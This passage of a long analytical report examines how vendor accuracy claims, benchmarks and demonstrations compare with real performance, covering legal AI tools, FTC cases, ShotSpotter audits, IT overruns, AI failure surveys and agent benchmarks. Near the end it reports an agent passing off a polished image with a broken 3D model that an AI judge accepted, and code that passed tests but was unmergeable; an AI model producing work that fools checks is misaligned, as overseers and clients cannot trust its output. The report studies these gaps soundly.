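The hallucination rate also depends on which responses are counted. Ask Practical Law AI, a second Thomson Reuters product, hallucinated on slightly more than one in six questions, about as often as Lexis+ AI. But it refused to answer, or gave no supporting sources, on 62% of the questions. Almost half of its remaining responses were hallucinations, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI.

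These results apply to the products of early 2024. The study does not cover the second version that LexisNexis released after the test. Thomson Reuters turned down three requests from Magesh and colleagues to test its main tool, and agreed only after they had published their first results.

### Workado's text detector

Workado advertised 98.3% accuracy for a tool that was supposed to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. The US Federal Trade Commission's complaint in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* traces that figure to a model that students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and it was 98.3% accurate on academic text. Workado promoted the tool mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing but did not test it on them. The students had tested the model on non-academic text and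 posted its lower accuracy online, where a buyer who looked up the model could have found it.

The FTC's press release confuses accuracy with sensitivity. It gives the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content as 53%, but according to the complaint, 53.2% is the share of AI-written, non-academic texts that the model detected. If the 74.5% accuracy comes from the same test and half of the texts were written by people, the model correctly classified about 96% of the human-written texts (2 × 74.5 − 53.2 = 95.8). The complaint says the tool would "do barely better than a coin toss" at spotting AI-written copy, but a coin toss would also wrongly flag half of the human-written texts, while on these assumptions the model wrongly flagged about 4%.

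### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv's scanners were in more than 800 American schools when the FTC brought a case against the company in 2024. The agency alleged that Evolv had advertised the scanners as able to detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. A single missed weapon would disprove the first claim, and in October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student.

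School officials responded by making the scanner more sensitive, and it then had a 50% false alarm rate. The FTC's announcement does not specify whether half of harmless students set off the alarm or half of all alarms were false. With 1,000 harmless students, staff would have to check 500 in the first case but perhaps only a few in the second. Either way, the school could not have both advertised benefits at once. Evolv said that a more sensitive setting it introduced in 2023 would still miss some knives, would cause more false alarms and might require more staff.

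Many customers have stayed with Evolv. NYU's *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action* notes that schools and sports venues reported high satisfaction and successful detections. These reports are evidence that the scanners are useful, but they do not show how many weapons the scanners miss, because staff usually do not find out about a knife that gets through.

### ShotSpotter

ShotSpotter listens for gunfire with microphones placed around a city. Employees of the company, now called SoundThinking, review the recordings and alert the police if they think they hear a shot. ShotSpotter advertises "a 97% accuracy rate, including a 0.5% false positive rate". Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), which SoundThinking paid for, found 97.63% accuracy for 2022. These figures count an alert as correct unless police report an error, even if officers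 find nothing at the scene.

Edgeworth checked whether departments that rarely report errors had raised the average accuracy. Excluding them lowered it by less than one percentage point. But this check only compares departments with one another, so it can't reveal errors that almost no department reports.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* covers gunshot alerts from eight months in 2022 and 2023. Of 940 alerts in June 2023, police confirmed 122 as shootings, judged 47 unfounded (firecrackers, for example) and could not confirm or rule out the other 771. Officers spent about 427 hours on the alerts they did not confirm.

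In a letter to the city, SoundThinking (2024) argued that the audit "measures the wrong thing", because a real shooting may leave no evidence. People who fire from cars may take the shell casings with them, witnesses may refuse to talk, and most gunfire does not lead to an emergency call. The company attached recordings from alerts that police never confirmed but that it considers obvious gunfire.

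This is a good reason not to treat every unconfirmed alert as false. Depending on how many of the 771 unconfirmed alerts were real, between 13% and 95% of that month's alerts were correct. But the 47 unfounded alerts alone make up 5% of the total, ten times the advertised false positive rate. One month in one city cannot disprove a national average, but either New York was unusually difficult for the system or many false alarms were missing from the company's count.

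The city's contract used yet another measure, which required a score of at least 90%:

score = alerts / (alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed)

False alarms raise this score because the formula counts every alert as a success. It counts a missed shooting only if the police learn of it some other way. In February 2022, its worst month in Manhattan that year, ShotSpotter issued 105 alerts there and missed or dismissed 30 shootings, so it scored 78%. Another 165 false alarms would have raised the score to 90%. In the months the auditors sampled, at most a fifth of alerts led to confirmed shootings. At that rate, the system would have detected 21 confirmed shootings in February and missed or dismissed 30.

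ShotSpotter brought police to some shootings that nobody had called in. In June 2023, 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings had no emergency call. Officers also arrived faster after ShotSpotter alerts than after emergency calls, but by less than the five minutes or so that public figures had suggested. Those figures compared ShotSpotter alerts with all critical emergency calls, including robberies. When the auditors looked only at calls about shots fired outdoors, the difference was 1 minute 38 seconds. The police department believes the real difference is larger, because people may wait before calling.

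Studies in other cities also leave the benefit in doubt. University of Michigan (2026) cites one in Chicago, where police found no gun-related crime after 89% of alerts, and another in Detroit that found no meaningful effect on response times.

### Pieces Technologies

Pieces makes software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. After an investigation, the Texas Attorney General called the company's figures "likely inaccurate". Pieces stands by its figures and denies wrongdoing, according to Healthcare Dive. Texas did not announce a measured rate, so outsiders can't tell which side is right.

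The claim would be very hard to prove because, by the rule of three, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 independent summaries without finding a severe hallucination. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, so there were enough to check. A hospital could have asked how many anyone had reviewed and what counted as "severe".

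### The evidence that US law requires

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. A company can break it by making a false or misleading claim, or by making a claim without adequate evidence at the time. The FTC therefore did not have to show how accurate Workado's detector was on marketing copy. The law also covers implied claims, so a company can break it with a literally true slogan that gives customers a false impression.

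The settlement described in the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) requires "competent and reliable evidence that is sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness". The case suggests that a sound test is not enough if it uses the wrong kind of data. The law firm Crowell & Moring writes in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standard for AI performance claims is still developing, but will probably require information about how the developer trained and tested the model.

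In autumn 2024, the FTC announced five cases over deceptive AI claims in a campaign called Operation AI Comply. Its case against Evolv followed later that year. Evolv had to let some schools cancel their contracts and may not misrepresent its scanners' performance. The FTC made the Workado order final in August 2025. For 20 years, whenever Workado advertises how well a detector works, it must keep its evidence and post a description of that evidence online within a day. States can act too, and Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* notes that Texas needed no new AI law for its settlement with Pieces. The settlement involved no payment but put conditions on the company's future marketing.

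These settlements are weaker evidence than a court judgment because the FTC can file a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law, and a settlement ends the case without a trial. Enforcement also comes too late for many buyers. Workado advertised 98% accuracy until about June 2024, and the final order came 14 months later.

### Why these cases give no average

These examples don't show that most AI companies exaggerate, because regulators and journalists tend to look into claims that already seem doubtful. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 claims are exaggerated, and investigators examine half of those but only 2% of the sound ones. They would examine 50 exaggerated claims and 18 sound ones, so 74% of the claims they examined would be exaggerated, compared with 10% of all claims. Exaggerated claims also get more publicity, because a staged video makes a better news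 story than an honest one.

Exaggeration may still be common despite this bias, because an exaggerated claim may go unnoticed if the product is obscure, if customers cannot test it, or if, as with ShotSpotter, nobody can establish the truth in most cases. To estimate how exaggerated claims are on average, researchers would have to choose claims by a rule that does not depend on how doubtful they look. The review of Epic's hospital tools came closer to this because it also included favourable results.

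## What does the record of enterprise software projects add?

Researchers have collected samples of ordinary business software projects, such as accounting and payroll systems, that include successes as well as disasters. Each project's budget is a prediction, made before the system goes into use, that can be compared with the final cost. Most of this software is not AI, but a company that buys an AI system also has to connect it to other systems, clean up its data, customise the product and get its staff to work differently. A good product can fail because of any of these tasks, which a demonstration normally doesn't show.

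*Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) describes how this happened at the clothing company Levi Strauss. In 2003 the company decided to replace its separate national computer systems with a single one from SAP, a German firm whose software already ran many large businesses. The proposed budget was less than $5 million. But Walmart, a major customer, required the new system to connect to its own supply software, and Levi Strauss's financial reporting procedures were not good enough. During the switch, Levi Strauss could not fill orders and closed its three US distribution centres for a week. It took a $192.5 million charge against its earnings in the second quarter of 2008.

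Difficult projects can also go nearly to plan. Emirates Bank started replacing parts of its core banking system in 2006, and a merger with another bank then doubled the project's size. The project finished 7% late and 18% over the initial estimate. Its managers resisted changes to its scope, divided it into separate modules, and judged every activity by whether it brought the system closer to launch.

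### How often projects go far over budget

Flyvbjerg and Budzier compared the budgets and final costs of 1,471 projects, which cost $167 million on average. The average overrun was 27%. One project in six had an extreme overrun, and these averaged 200%, so they cost three times their budget. Together, the two figures determine the average overrun x of all the other projects:

27 = (1/6 × 200) + (5/6 × x)

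This gives x = −7.6, so the other five-sixths cost about 8% less than budgeted on average. A buyer who plans for a 27% overrun will probably set aside too much money, but in one case out of six will set aside far too little.

Sellers often invite buyers to call a reference customer, an existing client who can describe how their project went. Even a buyer who could pick three customers at random would have a 58% chance (5/6 cubed) of reaching none with an extreme overrun, and would need 17 calls for a 95% chance of reaching at least one. Because sellers choose the reference customers, buyers learn even less about the risk from these calls.

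The sample is narrow, since public agencies ran 92% of the projects and 83% were in the United States, although Flyvbjerg and Budzier found little difference between these and the rest. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012) reports similar results for 1,355 public projects. The typical project was on budget and 24% late, while 18% went over budget by more than a quarter. The two samples are probably almost the same, since 92% of the first sample's 1,471 projects is 1,353, so the similar results are not independent confirmation.

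The 2012 analysis also found that standard software was more likely than custom-built software to go far over budget. The share was 24% for standard software (26% in one chart), compared with 18% for custom-built software. This is surprising, because buyers can see a standard product working before they pay for it. Customisation may partly explain the difference. The American retailer Kmart, for example, changed a new system so heavily that it would have been too expensive to maintain.

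A larger study, *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022), covers 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014. It includes both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of them. The median project cost exactly what was budgeted, but on average, projects cost 1.8 times their budgets.

The largest overruns follow a power law, so extreme overruns are much more common than they would be under a bell curve. Among projects that cost more than twice their budget, the share that cost more than x times their budget is about (x/2)^−1.3. So around 41% of these projects cost more than four times their budget, 12% more than ten times and 5% more than twenty times.

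The paper reports that 26.5% of observations, or 495 projects, cost more than twice their budget, but 495 is only 11% of 4,677. The 26.5% would make sense as a share of the projects that went over budget, and the lower figure fits the overall average better. On the fitted curve, projects that more than double their budget cost an average of 8.7 times as much as planned. If they make up 11% of the total, they contribute about 0.92 to the overall average of 1.8 times budget, and the remaining 89% cost almost exactly their budget on average. This is much like the 2011 result, with a small group of projects causing nearly all of the overspending.

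A single extreme project can noticeably change the average. One project with a budget of $1,500 cost $425,000, which raised the average for all 4,677 projects by 0.06. The true risk may also be higher than these figures, because only 29 of the 367 firms contacted agreed to take part and the data leave out cancelled projects.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that extreme overruns happen because the parts of a large system depend on one another. Levi Strauss's trouble with Walmart's software is consistent with this explanation. They also simulated projects with 300 components, about half of which had no links to others, while one had links to 75. In each run they made one component go over budget and added the same overrun to every component linked to it. Across 5,000 runs, the costs also followed a power law. They assumed that overruns spread in full, so the simulation shows only that links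 could cause extreme overruns.

### Three cases from court and audit records

In 2005 Waste Management, an American rubbish collection company, agreed to buy business software from SAP. Three years later it sued, alleging that SAP had promised a finished product that needed no customisation and had demonstrated it with a mock-up instead of the real software. It also said that SAP never got even a pilot working properly. SAP denied wrongdoing and blamed Waste Management for not defining its requirements or providing enough knowledgeable staff. SAP paid to settle the case in 2010, so no court decided who was right.

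If Waste Management's account is true, it might have discovered the problem by asking to process a day of its own bills during the demonstration, but if SAP's is true, a completely honest demonstration would not have saved the project.

One British dispute did lead to a court ruling. In 2000 the television company BSkyB chose EDS, an American IT firm, to build a customer service system for about £50 million. EDS said that it could have a first version running in nine months. BSkyB took over the work in 2002 and finished it in 2006, at a cost of about £265 million. In 2010 the High Court in London found that EDS had not properly analysed how long the work would take, and that the senior manager responsible knew this. The judge held that this was fraud, but rejected BSkyB's other fraud claims, including those about cost and technology. EDS, by then part of Hewlett-Packard, settled for £318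 million, far above the contract's limit on damages, which did not apply to fraud.

EDS lost because it had falsely implied that a proper analysis supported its nine-month forecast. A late project alone does not prove that the seller lied about the date. Before signing, a buyer can ask to see the analysis behind a forecast, which is easier than judging whether nine months is reasonable.

Birmingham City Council in England bought Oracle Fusion to replace an SAP system. Oracle Fusion is a standard package for accounts, payroll and staff records, and it already worked for other organisations. The council had a rule, "adopt, not adapt", that it would change its own procedures to fit the software. Its auditor, Grant Thornton, found that it had customised the software instead.

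The system went live in April 2022, a year late. According to Novaknown's *Birmingham's £128m Oracle Failure Lands on Residents, Not Suppliers* (2026), officials had received a "red" warning about late payments and wrong accounts, and the council was still changing the design until two weeks before launch. Nobody had tested four core parts, including the main accounts and the custom-built tool for matching them against bank statements. The tool did not work, the system assigned about £2 billion of transactions wrongly, and the council could not produce auditable accounts.

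Birmingham City Council's 2019 plan budgeted £19.965 million for the system. By November 2026 the council had spent £128.1 million, 6.4 times as much, on two attempts to install it. The second attempt went live in August 2026 without serious faults, but it leaves out schools, which the original budget had covered. The MJ's *IT woes to cost Birmingham City Council more than £90m* reports that Grant Thornton had earlier expected an overspend of at least £90 million. The overspend has now reached £108 million.

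The full cost depends on what one counts. Data Center Dynamics reports an estimate of £216.5 million by April 2026, including lost savings and weaker tax collection, from the Audit Reform Lab, a research group at the University of Sheffield. The council became effectively bankrupt in 2023. The Conversation notes that the council blamed equal-pay claims in its official notices, but Audit Reform Lab (2024) considers Oracle the more likely explanation. The £128.1 million figure is the firmest because it does not depend on how much of the council's wider trouble the software caused.

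### Reference-class forecasting

A buyer can use records of past projects to correct an optimistic plan. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) explains a method for this, reference-class forecasting, which is based on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky.

1. The forecaster finds a group of similar, finished projects. The group should be large enough for useful statistics, but every project in it should be truly comparable. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019) suggests starting with at least 20 to 30.
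2. The forecaster records how each project turned out and sets out the full range of results.
3. The forecaster decides where the new project belongs in that range. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) starts from the assumption that it will do no better or worse than the others.

Kahneman once worked on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the others had taken seven to ten years, and thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. The expert had known these facts but had not used them in the first estimate.

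*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes an early practical use of past projects' results to forecast costs, for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters estimated a cost of £255 million and added 25% for risk, for a total of about £319 million. An independent review used the results of 46 rail projects and concluded that even a budget of £357 million would have a 50% chance of being too small. A budget of £400 million would reduce that chance to 20%. Edinburgh later built a single line from parts of two planned ones, so the forecast is hard to check.

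The same paper explains how to include a forecaster's own knowledge of the project. Suppose similar projects cost $7 billion on average, but the forecaster expects this one to cost $4 billion. The forecaster's past estimates have a correlation of 0.6 with actual costs. The corrected forecast is:

7 + 0.6 × (4 − 7) = $5.2 billion

With a correlation of 1, the forecaster would keep the $4 billion, and with a correlation of 0 would use the $7 billion average.

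This formula is less suitable for software because a few extreme projects can change the average so much, so a range of outcomes is more useful. Based on the figures from Flyvbjerg and colleagues, a council planning to spend £20 million would have about an 11% chance of spending more than £40 million and a 2% chance of spending more than Birmingham's £128 million. Reference-class forecasting would therefore have shown Birmingham that its cost could realistically more than double, though it would not have predicted the actual bill. The council could then have decided in advance when to stop.

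### Can older projects tell us anything about AI?

Flyvbjerg accepts that comparable past projects are harder to find when a project uses a new technology, but he replies to managers who say there are none that most projects are new only to the organisation doing them. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) argues that new technology makes managers overestimate how much their project differs from others. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, calls this "uniqueness bias".

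Budzier and Flyvbjerg found in 2012 that projects whose staff called them unique were three times as likely to have extreme overruns. The staff may have been right, and unusual projects may be riskier. Either way, when a project seems unusual, that is a reason to plan for a wider range of costs.

For AI, the objection is partly right. A buyer can't use records of payroll systems to estimate how often a language model will invent a citation, so that needs separate testing. But those records can help predict the cost of connecting the model to other systems and changing how people work. *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing* (Sweeney, 2026) cites research by the consulting firm McKinsey, which found that redesigning workflows was the organisational factor most strongly associated with financial benefits from generative AI.

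An early AI project at MD Anderson, a cancer hospital in Texas, ran into problems familiar from other software projects. In 2012 the hospital began working with IBM on a system to advise doctors on cancer treatment. It used Watson, the AI system that had beaten human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* the year before. A University of Texas audit in 2016 found that the hospital had spent about $62 million on outside companies and was still not using the system to treat patients.

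While the project was under way, MD Anderson moved to a new record system from Epic. The team had tested the adviser with the old system, and it did not work with the new one. The auditors' report shows that the hospital spent $62 million without being able to use Watson's advice in its ordinary work. The auditors said explicitly that they were not judging the science or the system's abilities, so their report is not evidence that the advice was bad. Watson's victory on a quiz show gave no information about the risk that a hospital would be unable to use it.

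### Failure rates for AI projects

Widely quoted failure rates for software projects were disputed long before AI. The Standish Group, a research firm, once reported an average cost overrun of 189%. In *Double Whammy*, Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013) note that Standish measured the size of overruns only in projects that had them. They also cite a review of ten surveys that found average overruns of 33% to 34%. Other researchers criticised Standish for choosing too many failures and for not explaining how it collected its data.

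Many of the figures about AI now come from four surveys. Project NANDA, a research group at MIT, reported in 2025 that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. That year, S&P Global Market Intelligence reported that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI projects, up from 17% a year earlier. Sweeney cites a 2026 survey by Gartner, a research and advisory firm, in which 22% of organisations had spread AI across several business units or put it first in their planning. The article *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* covers a survey by Sinch, a communications company. Project NANDA, S&P, Gartner and Sinch each appear to have paid for their own survey.

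| Survey | Who took part | Headline figure | What it counted | What the publisher does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT NANDA | 52 organisations interviewed and 153 leaders surveyed at conferences | 95% | No measurable effect on profit and loss | Develops systems for AI agents |
| S&P Global | About 1,000 IT and business staff in North America and Europe | 42% | Abandoned most AI projects before full use | Sells business research |
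| Gartner | 1,303 respondents | 22% | AI in several business units, or an "AI-first" approach | Sells research and advice |
| Sinch | 2,527 senior decision-makers in 10 countries | 74% | Rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent | Sells communications infrastructure |

In NANDA's figures, a quarter of the organisations that piloted an AI tool built for a particular task put one into successful use. Of all the organisations, 60% had looked into such tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had succeeded. These figures do not support the common claim that 95% of AI pilots fail, because the 95% includes the 40% of organisations that never looked into such a tool and the 40% that looked but never ran a pilot. About 40% of organisations used general-purpose chatbots successfully, far more than the 5% for task-specific tools.

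The measure of success was also demanding. Bordoloi (2025), in *95% Companies Failing with AI?*, points out that AI can have benefits even where there is "no measurable P&L impact", and that many employees were using it on their own initiative. Suppose 50 people each save two hours a week for 46 weeks, and an hour of their time costs £30. The saving is worth £138,000 a year, which is about 0.1% of costs in a company that spends £100 million a year. It would be very hard to see in the accounts, especially if nobody left and the staff did other work in the time saved.

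Gartner's figure measures how widely a company uses AI, not whether the AI works. A hospital that used AI successfully, but only to read mammograms, would not be in the 22%, so the figure doesn't show that the other 78% failed.

Sinch's 74% partly depends on how many agents each company has. If each agent independently has a 20% chance of being rolled back, a company with six agents has a 74% chance of reporting at least one rollback. A company that rolls back one agent may also keep using others. Since 62% of companies had agents in use, at least 36% had rolled back one agent and were still using another, if the two percentages refer to the same companies.

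Among companies with the most developed rules for managing AI, 81% had rolled back an agent. Daniel Morris, Sinch's chief product officer, thinks better monitoring helps them notice problems sooner. That may be true, but those companies may simply have more agents. If each agent had an independent 20% chance of being rolled back, 79% of companies with seven agents would have rolled back at least one, as would 83% of companies with eight. Sinch also found that satisfaction with communications infrastructure predicted success better than spending or good management rules did. Sinch sells that infrastructure, so the finding would be more convincing if someone else confirmed it.

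None of these surveys gives a failure rate comparable to the overruns in the software studies, which were calculated from recorded budgets and costs. To estimate the cost of an AI project, a buyer is better off starting with the record of software projects than with any of the four headline figures.

### Why abandoning a pilot can be a good result

S&P Global's 42% may even include companies that tested their ideas well. Suppose a company has ten ideas for using AI. Each pilot costs £100,000, and each full introduction another £2 million. Three of the ideas would each bring in £4 million, and the other seven nothing. If the company introduces all ten without testing them, it spends £20 million, receives £12 million and loses £8 million. If it pilots all ten and introduces only the three good ones, it spends £7 million, receives the same £12 million and gains £5 million. It has then abandoned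 70% of its projects, so it would count towards the 42%.

Birmingham made the opposite mistake when it launched despite the red warning. If it had stopped in early 2022, it would have had to explain an abandoned project, but residents would probably have paid much less.

Real pilots do not always separate good ideas from bad ones. A hospital that gave up on the model for infants' kidneys after its first silent trial would have lost a good tool. A company may also abandon an AI pilot because the money runs out, which teaches it little about the product. Budzier and Flyvbjerg found in 2012 that half of public IT projects had recently had their budgets cut, by 75% on average.

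A rollback after launch is usually worse than an abandoned pilot, because customers have already encountered the fault. In Sinch's survey, the most common trigger for a rollback was the exposure of customer data, followed by hallucinations or risks to the brand. In 16% of cases, the company could not identify the cause.

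## How well do tests and demonstrations predict what agents do in real work?

Surveys that count abandoned agents rarely record the agents' test scores. A few researchers have made a more direct comparison by showing an agent's test work to the people who would normally accept or reject it.

### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, gives an agent a reported problem from an open-source project and runs automated tests on its solution. In a real project, the maintainers who look after the code also read each proposed change and decide whether to merge it. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 changes written by five AI models. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

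Maintainers sometimes reject good code, so METR also had them review changes by human developers that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. The adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points below the automated test scores. Even after this adjustment, about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been good enough to merge.

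Some of the rejected changes only broke the project's style rules, but others damaged another part of the program or did not fix the reported problem. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had similar numbers of changes that passed the tests (61 and 63), but the maintainers found GPT-5's code quality much weaker.

The comparison put the agents at a disadvantage by giving them a single attempt, while a human developer would normally read the reviewer's comments and try again. But the maintainers also overlooked missing tests, which they would usually require. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The 24 points therefore show how wrong a buyer could be by taking the score literally, but they don't establish what the models were incapable of.

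Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write them to check one particular fix, so they may reject a different solution that works. In METR's sample, maintainers looked at failed attempts on 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid change.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 projects, including product designs, animated advertisements and floor plans. Freelancers had already done most of them for paying clients. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each agent received the original brief and files, and trained evaluators compared its work with the professional's. An agent succeeded if its work was at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it.

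In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Later results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, except those for the last three models in the table, which come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Model | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
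| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% |

The increase is equivalent to going from 6 of the 240 projects to 99 in 13 months. A company that used the first result to make a five-year plan, assuming agents could not do this work, would have needed a new plan within about a year.

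A rise of this kind can suddenly change a buying decision. Suppose a company that pays freelancers $200 per project starts giving every project to an agent first. The agent costs $50 per project, and the company pays someone $20 to check the result. If the work is not good enough, it hires a freelancer as before. The agent saves money only if it succeeds on more than 35% of projects (70 / 200). At a 21.3% success rate, the average project costs $227, so the company is better off without the agent. At 41.3%, the average project costs $187.

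The increase isn't entirely due to better models. The Center for AI Safety also gave the newer agents it tested control of ordinary desktop programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the work or the money ran out. The software around a model can greatly affect its score. *AlphaEval* (2026) tested agents on 94 tasks taken from companies' own work, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64 out of 100 in one coding program, Claude Code, but 53 in another, Codex. A buyer who plans to use different software from the tester's should therefore expect a different score.

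The index also leaves out a lot of freelance work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking to the client or whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The professionals who had finished the projects supplied the briefs, so each brief contained enough information to do the job. Real clients often leave things out or change their minds, so an agent that succeeds on 41% of these projects may do worse for them.

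### Why last year's gap is a poor correction

METR's result does not justify subtracting 24 points from every coding score. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the subtraction would give a model that scored 20% a negative acceptance rate. METR also could not establish how the gap was changing. It seemed to grow by about 10 points a year, but when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the growth was much smaller and could easily have been due to chance.

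The Center for AI Safety found that such a correction can fail on newer models. Human evaluation of freelance projects is slow, so the center built an AI judge and adjusted it until the overall success rate it gave four older models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. On two newer models, the judge's acceptance rates were two to three times the human rates. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.3% and 8.3%.

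One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why. For a bathroom redesign, the agent submitted an attractive picture from an image generator and a crude, misshapen 3D model. The model's flaws were visible only when the file was opened in the right program, which the AI judge could not do reliably. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human evaluators did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so a buyer could use it to choose between two agents but not to decide how many freelancers to keep.

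### Research tasks at OpenAI

Some of the best recent figures from real work come from OpenAI, which estimates how often its researchers' coding agents finish a task without human help. OpenAI published the results in *Research acceleration* (2026), and EconoTimes summarised them in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
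|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Staff wanted these tasks done, so the figures are closer to deployment than benchmark results are. But staff chose which tasks to give to agents, and OpenAI warns that their choices may have changed. Suppose agents complete 70% of routine tasks and 10% of difficult ones. If the routine share of the work rises from 22% to 60%, the overall success rate doubles from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. Conversely, researchers who come to trust the agents may give them harder tasks, in which case the table understates the improvement.

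Success also varied by the kind of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems but 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users, so an average of the two rates would be a poor forecast for either kind.

An agent may also have needed a person's help to finish a task. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, reports that OpenAI said in September that its agents could handle well-defined research tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours if "handle" allows for help, but a buyer who expected the agent to work unaided would be disappointed.

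Tests with answers that a program can check probably predict performance on similar work better than on work that needs judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest tests of public models, which included both kinds of work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress on some abilities is still exponential, but models were weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI models, its staff found none of the designs useful.

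How long a task takes a person does not always predict how hard it is for an agent. Agents did worse on OpenAI's longer tasks, but the Center for AI Safety found no such decline across freelance projects. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. A company should therefore be careful about using results on long coding tasks to predict success on long tasks in another trade.

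### Doing the same task every time

A benchmark score usually comes from one attempt at each task, but a shop needs its agent to process refunds correctly every day. *τ-bench* (2024), which tests agents on customer service for a simulated shop and airline, introduced a measure of this consistency called pass^k ("pass hat k"). It is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. An older measure, pass@k, is the probability of at least one success in k attempts.

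If an agent makes n attempts at a task and succeeds in c of them, the estimate for that task is:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Suppose an agent succeeds in three attempts out of four. There are six possible pairs of attempts, and both attempts succeed in three of them, so pass^2 is 3/6, or 50%. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 100%.

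*Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites a *τ-bench* result in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, was only 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.61^8). It was much higher because GPT-4o did some tasks fairly reliably and its failures were concentrated in others.

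Newer models can be far more consistent. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran several models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58.3% of its attempts and completed 46.9% of the tasks all 20 times. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 46.3% of its attempts but completed only 11.8% of the tasks all 20 times. Most of GPT-6 Astra's successes therefore came from tasks it completed every time. A company could identify those tasks and assign it only those.

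These estimates are slightly high, because a task with 19 successes in 20 attempts still counts as 0.36 of a task (0.95 to the power 20). GPT-5.2 succeeded in all 20 attempts on 44 tasks (8.7%).

Kimi-K3 completed 93.9% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but only 17.6% in all 20, a measure called pass^20. A presenter allowed 20 takes per task could therefore film it succeeding at nearly every one. Ranking models by a single attempt can also mislead a buyer, since GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts and second on pass^20.

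The right measure depends on what happens after a failure. If a programmer can run tests on ten attempts and keep one that works, the more relevant measure is pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If each attempt sends money to a customer, the company needs a high pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

### Anthropic's shop

The measured comparisons show how large the gap between test results and real work can be, but often not why an agent failed. The best evidence of why is usually a postmortem, an account of what went wrong and its causes, especially one written by the people who ran the system and can read its records.

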